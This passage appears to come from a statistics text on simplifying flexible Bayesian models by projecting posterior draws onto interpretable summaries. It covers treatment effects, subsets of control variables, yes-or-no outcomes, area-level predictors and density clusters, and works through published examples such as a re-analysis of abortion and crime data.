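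Rudin's case is much stronger when a model makes decisions about individuals and a summary supplies the reasons. Suppose a bank approves loans when the example function is positive, and shows applicants the additive summary. An applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2 scores −6 and is refused, but the summary predicts 7.8, well above the approval threshold. A summary R² of 70%, or even 95%, does not help that applicant. The bank could check the gap between the score and the summary for each applicant and withhold the summary when the gap is large, but then some applicants would get no reason.

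The bank could instead let the summary make the decisions. The stated reasons would then be the real ones, so the objection about fidelity would no longer apply. But the bank should now judge the summary by its accuracy on new cases rather than its closeness to the full model, and compare it with readable models fitted directly to the outcomes. Those models can be more accurate, as the ordinary linear regression was in Eshbaugh's insurance example.

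Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Analysts who use BART or a Gaussian process could do this with little extra work. If ANOVA-BART or a plain additive model predicts new cases as well as the flexible model and is enough to answer the question, it is the better choice for decisions about people. The flexible model is still useful as a benchmark, because it is hard to judge a readable model's accuracy without knowing how much better a less restricted model could do.

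## What else can be summarised this way?

Posterior summarisation requires draws of some function and a measure of how far a simple function lies from each draw. Besides an average outcome, the function drawn can be the effect of a treatment, the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, each resident's contribution to an area's vote, or a whole probability distribution. Squared error suits only some of these functions. Interval inflation often has no equivalent, because nobody observes the quantity being summarised.

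### Who benefits from a treatment

A treatment effect compares two outcomes for the same case, one with treatment and one without, and only one of them ever happens. Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2020) therefore gave the effect its own function in the Bayesian causal forest:

$$y = \mu(x) + \tau(x)\, z + \varepsilon,$$

where z is 1 for treated cases and 0 for the rest. The function μ(x) is the expected outcome without treatment, and τ(x) is the change that treatment causes in cases with characteristics x. Each is a separate sum of trees. The causal reading requires x to include every confounder, meaning anything that influences both who gets treated and the outcome.

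Every posterior draw contains a complete treatment effect function τ, so the analyst can project it onto a linear, additive or tree summary as before. In a linear summary, the slope for age describes how the treatment effect changes with age. In a tree summary, the leaves are groups that benefit more or less from the treatment.

Summarising the predicted outcome instead could hide all of this. Suppose that half the cases receive treatment at random, the effect averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest of the predicted outcome has a variance of 1. A summary that gives everyone the same effect of 0.2 can still reproduce 99.8% of the variation in the predicted outcome, even though its R² as a summary of τ is zero.

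*Estimating heterogeneous effects of continuous exposures using Bayesian tree ensembles* (Woody, Carvalho and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to exposures that vary by degree, so that τ(x) becomes a slope. The paper uses this model to re-examine a disputed claim by Donohue and Levitt (2001) that legal abortion in the 1970s lowered US crime in the 1990s. The data have 624 observations, one per state per year for 48 states from 1985 to 1997. The outcome is the log murder rate, and the exposure is an average of past abortion rates, weighted by the ages of offenders. The controls are state, year and eight social, economic and policy variables.

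The average effect was −0.203, with a 95% interval from −0.365 to −0.047, so one more unit of exposure lowers the murder rate by about 18%. A model with the same effect everywhere gave −0.181. The estimated effect was strongest in states such as Texas and close to zero in Kansas.

To describe the rest of the variation, Woody and colleagues projected τ onto a constant for each state plus six curves. Only the curve for welfare payments to poor families, measured 15 years earlier, varied much. High payments moved the effect towards zero by about 0.08, which is 40% of the average effect, but the interval was wide. They then subtracted each state's average effect and fitted a tree, which split once, also on welfare payments. The posterior for the difference between the two groups had a tall peak near zero and a long tail towards a weaker effect where payments were high.

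They call this tentative evidence, which seems right. The agreement between the curve and the tree adds little evidence, because both summarise the same posterior. The article also gives no summary R² for either, so readers can't tell how much of the variation in τ each summary misses.

Even a perfect summary of τ can mislead if the effect model is wrong. In a simulation, the effect of z was curved and didn't depend on x. When x and z were correlated, the estimated effect varied with x anyway, because x helped to predict where each case lay on the curve. Woody and colleagues check for this by grouping cases with similar estimated effects and plotting y − μ̂(x) against z within each group. The points should follow a straight line. They did in all eight groups of the murder data, while the simulated data showed clear curves.

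### Leaving out control variables

Researchers often refit a regression with different controls to see whether the treatment effect persists. Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2020), in *Bayesian inference for treatment effects under nested subsets of controls*, replace the refitting with projection. The full model is a linear regression on the treatment and all the controls. They project each draw onto the treatment and a chosen subset of the controls, using the same least-squares formula as for the crime data, but only the treatment coefficient is of interest here.

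The toy example has a true treatment effect of 0.1 and six independent controls. If control j shifts the treatment by γ_j and the outcome by β_j, and both noise variances are 1, then removing control j adds β_jγ_j/(1 + γ_j²) to the expected treatment coefficient.

| Control removed | Shift in treatment | Shift in outcome | Expected treatment coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.10 |
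| X₁ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| X₂ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| X₃ | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| X₄ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| X₅ | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| X₆ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |

Removing X₅ does not change the estimate but halves its posterior variance, because X₅ explained variation in the treatment that the model can now use to estimate the effect. To rank a long list of controls, Woody and colleagues repeatedly remove the one whose removal changes the posterior mean of the effect least. A search based on predictions might drop a control that barely improves them because the treatment can stand in for it, and this would bias the estimated effect.

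Woody and colleagues also apply the method to the murder data. The full model has 176 control terms, including a separate quadratic time trend for every state, and its estimated effect is slightly positive with an interval that includes zero. Projecting onto Donohue and Levitt's original 67 terms gives a negative effect. As terms are added to move from this summary to the full model, the negative result disappears only when the quadratic trends enter. Woody and colleagues conclude that the negative effect is generally robust, and that so many extra terms probably obscure it.

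The projection can't show whether the state trends are confounders. If they are, dropping them biases the estimate, as dropping X₁ does in the table. If they aren't, the full model's estimate is only imprecise. The method assumes that the full model contains every confounder, and under that assumption the full model's estimate is the one to believe.

The tree-based analysis found a clear negative effect with the same underlying variables, probably because its prior favours shallow trees, which discourages a separate curved trend for every state. The disagreement is therefore between the two full models, so no summary of either can resolve it.

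The projected intervals also need careful interpretation. They were narrower than the refitted ones for every set of controls, and in many cases only the projected interval excluded zero. With flat priors, as in the crime data, the two methods can differ only in the noise variance, and projection keeps the full model's smaller variance. The narrower intervals therefore don't show whether the shorter list of controls is adequate.

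### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome, each draw gives a probability p_i for case i. A logistic summary gives a probability q_i whose log-odds, log[q_i/(1 − q_i)], are a linear function of the inputs. The analyst could minimise the squared differences between p_i and q_i, but the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_i \left[ p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} + (1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i} \right].$$

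One reason is that equal differences in probability aren't equally serious. Replacing a risk of 50% with 41% has the same squared error as replacing 10% with 1%, but the second mistake turns a substantial risk into a negligible one. The divergence is 0.016 for the first and 0.144 for the second. For small differences, the divergence is roughly (p − q)²/[2p(1 − p)], so a given error counts about 25 times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5.

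The fitting equations give another reason. Minimising the divergence leads to

$$\sum_i x_i (p_i - q_i) = 0,$$

which is ordinary logistic regression with probabilities in place of the observed outcomes. With an intercept, the summary's average probability equals the full model's. Squared error multiplies each term by q_i(1 − q_i), which is close to zero when the summary is confidently wrong. The fit then has little incentive to correct its worst mistakes, and it can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.

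The computation needs no special software. *Bayesian projection approaches to variable selection and exploring model uncertainty* (2009) notes that regression programs commonly don't check whether outcomes are whole numbers, so they accept the full model's fitted values, p_i, as outcomes. For programs that do check, the analyst can list each case twice, as a yes with weight p_i and as a no with weight 1 − p_i.

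Linero found this divergence less biased than a weighted projection of the log-odds. Those experiments did not include squared error on probabilities, so the case against squared error rests on the arguments above.

The point summary still depends only on the posterior mean of each p_i, but unlike in least squares, the map from probabilities to coefficients is nonlinear. The point summary therefore differs from the average of the projected draws, as in the earlier example with odds.

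Summary R² needs a replacement too. *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections* (Peltola, 2018) uses "relative explanatory power", which is one minus the ratio of the summary's divergence from the full model to the divergence of a model with no inputs. Like R², it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a summary no better than a constant.

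Peltola uses 1,000 altered copies of a single image as the predictive locations to explain a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. For an 8 that the network misclassified as a 3, the explanatory power of a logistic summary levelled off at about 0.85 however many pixels it used. A linear function of the pixels therefore can't fully reproduce the network's behaviour, even around one image.

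When an outcome has more than two categories, the analyst can list each case once per category and weight each copy by the full model's probability for that category. *Projection predictive variable selection for discrete response families with finite support* (Weber, 2023) presents an exact projection for any outcome with finitely many categories. In a simulation with ordered categories, it did as well as or better than an existing approximation that works on a hidden continuous scale, but took much longer. Weber recommends the approximation for early model building and the exact method for final results. The approximation isn't available for unordered categories, such as cancer subtypes.

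### Predictors that are whole populations

In the election analysis by Linero and colleagues, the outcome belongs to an area but the inputs belong to its residents. The outcome is the Democratic share of the vote minus the Republican share. Their model, DistBART, predicts it by averaging a function ψ over the area's residents:

$$f(G_i) = \int \psi(x)\, G_i(dx),$$

where G_i is the distribution of characteristics in area i and ψ is a sum of trees. A tree that splits once, at age 65, contributes the share of residents over 65. A tree that then splits on sex contributes the share of women over 65.

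They project ψ, not f, onto an additive function. If ψ were additive, the prediction would depend only on an area's age distribution, income distribution and so on, taken separately. Whether the old residents were also the poor ones would make no difference. The summary R² of about 30% therefore means combinations matter a great deal in the fitted ψ, and the model's most important feature combined age with sex.

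In the additive summary, education beyond high school shifted the vote sharply towards the Democrats, while both low and very high incomes shifted it towards the Republicans. Linero and colleagues also refitted the model, leaving out one characteristic at a time. Leaving out race reduced accuracy most, followed by sex, employment status and age.

These curves describe areas. If an area gains a few low-income residents, the model predicts a shift towards the Republicans, but that shift could come from the new residents' neighbours rather than from the new residents themselves.

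The 30% measures the additive summary's error for single residents, so it also can't be used to judge how well the summary predicts votes. The prediction for an area averages those errors. Least squares makes them average zero over the reference population, so an area with the same mix of residents would have no error. Areas with an unusual mix could have large errors. A second R², computed over the 979 areas, would measure how much of the error remains after averaging.

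### Densities and clusters

Some analyses estimate the distribution of the data and have no outcome to predict. Flexible Bayesian models such as the Dirichlet process mixture do this by adding up an unlimited number of normal distributions. They fit well but often use far more components than there are real groups. Bolfarine, Lopes and Carvalho (2025), in *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models*, project such a model onto a mixture of a few normal distributions.

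Their loss for a candidate density g is −log g(ỹ), where ỹ is a new observation drawn from the full model's predictive density f̃. Its expected value is KL(f̃ ‖ g) plus a constant. They simulate 2,000 values from f̃ and fit the mixture to them by maximum likelihood for each k up to some limit, such as 10.

To choose k, they compute log[g(ỹ)/f̃(ỹ)] for every simulated value. The average estimates the negative of the divergence, so it rises towards zero as the mixture improves. They plot the average and the spread against k and choose a small k at which the average is close to zero and the spread is narrow. As with summary R², what counts as close is a judgement. They fit and score the mixture on the same simulated values, which makes larger mixtures look slightly better than they are. Scoring on a fresh simulated sample would avoid this.

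With k fixed, they simulate a new data set from each posterior draw and fit a k-part mixture to it, which gives a band around the density. They also assign every real observation to its most probable component in each draw. The share of draws in which an observation's assignment differs from its most common one measures the uncertainty about that assignment. The software can number the components differently in each draw, so they first sort the components by location.

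On 1,000 simulated points from three overlapping groups, the Dirichlet process mixture's own clusters misclassified 24.2% of the points, while its three-component summary misclassified 7.9%. But a normal mixture fitted directly to the data misclassified only 8.6%, so most of the improvement came from using a small mixture rather than from summarising the larger one. On thyroid tests from 215 patients with three known diagnoses, the summary of another flexible model misclassified 6% of patients, compared with 2.8% for that model's own clusters and 3.7% for the direct fit.

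The summary's advantage is that it describes a model the analyst already trusts to estimate the density, and it includes uncertainty. These results don't show that it finds groups better than simpler methods do. A component also isn't necessarily a group, since one skewed group can need two or three bell curves.

### What carries over and what doesn't

The overall procedure of Woody and colleagues stays the same for all these targets, and it still depends on a good full model. Only the discrepancy and the checks need rebuilding.

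| Target | Function to simplify | Discrepancy | Measure of fidelity | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect | τ(x) | Squared error | Summary R² for τ | Shape of the effect within groups |
| Effect with fewer controls | Full linear predictor | Squared error | Change in the treatment coefficient | Whether the full model has all confounders |
| Yes-or-no outcome | Probability | Kullback-Leibler | Relative explanatory power | Errors at very low and high probabilities |
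| Area outcome | ψ(x) | Squared error over residents | Summary R² for ψ | Errors after averaging within areas |
| Density or clusters | Density | Kullback-Leibler | Average log ratio of densities | Fresh simulated sample |

The amount of computation also depends on the discrepancy. For the targets with squared error, one fixed matrix still converts all the draws into summaries at once, as long as any smoothing penalty stays fixed. Logistic summaries need a separate iterative fit for every draw. Mixture summaries need both an iterative fit and a simulated data set for every draw, so their bands include some simulation noise. Bolfarine and colleagues found that outliers among the simulated values can distort the fit.
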